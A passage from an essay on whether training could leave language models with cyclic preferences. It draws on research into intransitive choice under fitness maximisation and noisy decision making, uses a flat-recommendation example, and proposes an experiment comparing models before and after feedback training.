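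### When selection favours a cycle

Natural selection can favour intransitive choice under some conditions, even though it also rewards agents by a single quantity, the number of descendants they leave, and has had far longer to act than training has. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, show that an animal can choose intransitively and still maximise its fitness. The animal's best choice now depends on what it can expect later, and the options in front of it may be evidence about that.

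This carries over to language models almost directly, because a request is also evidence about the person making it. Suppose an assistant recommends flats and clients reward it according to how well the flat suits them. Clients short of money tend to ask about A and B, and A suits them better because it is cheaper. Light sleepers tend to ask about B and C, and B suits them better because it is quieter. People who work long hours at the office tend to ask about C and A, and C suits them better because it is nearer to work. An assistant that learns this chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and earns more reward than any assistant with one fixed ranking, so training on that reward would create the cycle and keep it there. Each client has a consistent ranking, and the assistant is only guessing which kind of client it has. But a trader who chose the pairs himself could lead the assistant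 around the cycle, since it would draw the same conclusions from his offers.

Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, use a mathematical model to show that the best possible brain of a limited size may consist of parts that work against one another. A neural network also has a limited size, so conflict among its parts would not prove that training had failed. Whether such conflict produces cyclic choices depends on how the network combines the parts.

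Tsetsos and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, come closest to majority voting, and they tested their model on people. They argue that people who compare two streams of values tend to discard whichever value is lower at that moment. With the flats, this means that each criterion adds its score only to the flat that wins on it:

| Comparison | First flat keeps | Second flat keeps |
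|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 |
| B against C | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 |
| C against A | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 |

Discarding the lower score on each criterion can produce majority cycles, but it makes choices more accurate when noise disturbs the final comparison. Suppose one flat scores 3, 2 and 4 and another scores 2, 3 and 2. The first leads by 9 to 7 on full totals, and by 7 to 3 after the losing scores are discarded. If the final comparison has random error with a standard deviation of 3, the better flat wins 75 per cent of the time with full totals and 91 per cent with the discarding rule. Tsetsos and colleagues predicted that the rule would lead to cyclic choices among equal options when each wins more often against the next in a circle, and they found such choices in a further experiment.

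Discarding information is an advantage only when there is noise. Without noise, adding everything up is always right, while discarding information can favor the worse option. For example, a flat with scores of 3, 3 and 1 would beat one with 2, 2 and 4, although its total is lower. A language model has something like this noise, because it usually draws its answer at random according to the probabilities it has computed. But it has a simpler remedy than a brain may have. If a gap of 2 between two answers is too small to be reliable, training can enlarge the network's weights until the gap is 4, without discarding anything. Noise is therefore a weaker reason to expect cycles in networks than in people, unless something prevents networks from scaling up the difference. The argument from evidence in the options doesn't depend on noise, and it seems to me to describe the likelier way for training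 to leave a model with cycles.

### Following one model through its training

No published experiment seems to have tracked cycles in one language model across the stages of its training. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in larger models, but those models also differed in data and design. They also trained simple linear probes to predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity. The probes did little better than chance on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and came close to the full utility model on larger ones. If larger models store something like one score per outcome and choose by it, that would explain their fewer cycles. But the probes could only have found a ranking, because the researchers trained them on utilities that already assumed one.

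A direct test would be easy to run, because developers of many open-weight models publish both the finished model and a version from before training on human feedback. A researcher could ask both versions to choose between the same pairs of options, with the same wording and with each pair in both orders. Some pairs would come from trios whose options would score differently under the training reward, and others from trios whose options would score the same. If the selection argument is right, the finished model should have fewer cycles than the earlier version in the first kind of trio and about as many in the second. If the feedback itself was circular and the developers used a preference model that can represent cycles, the finished model might have more.
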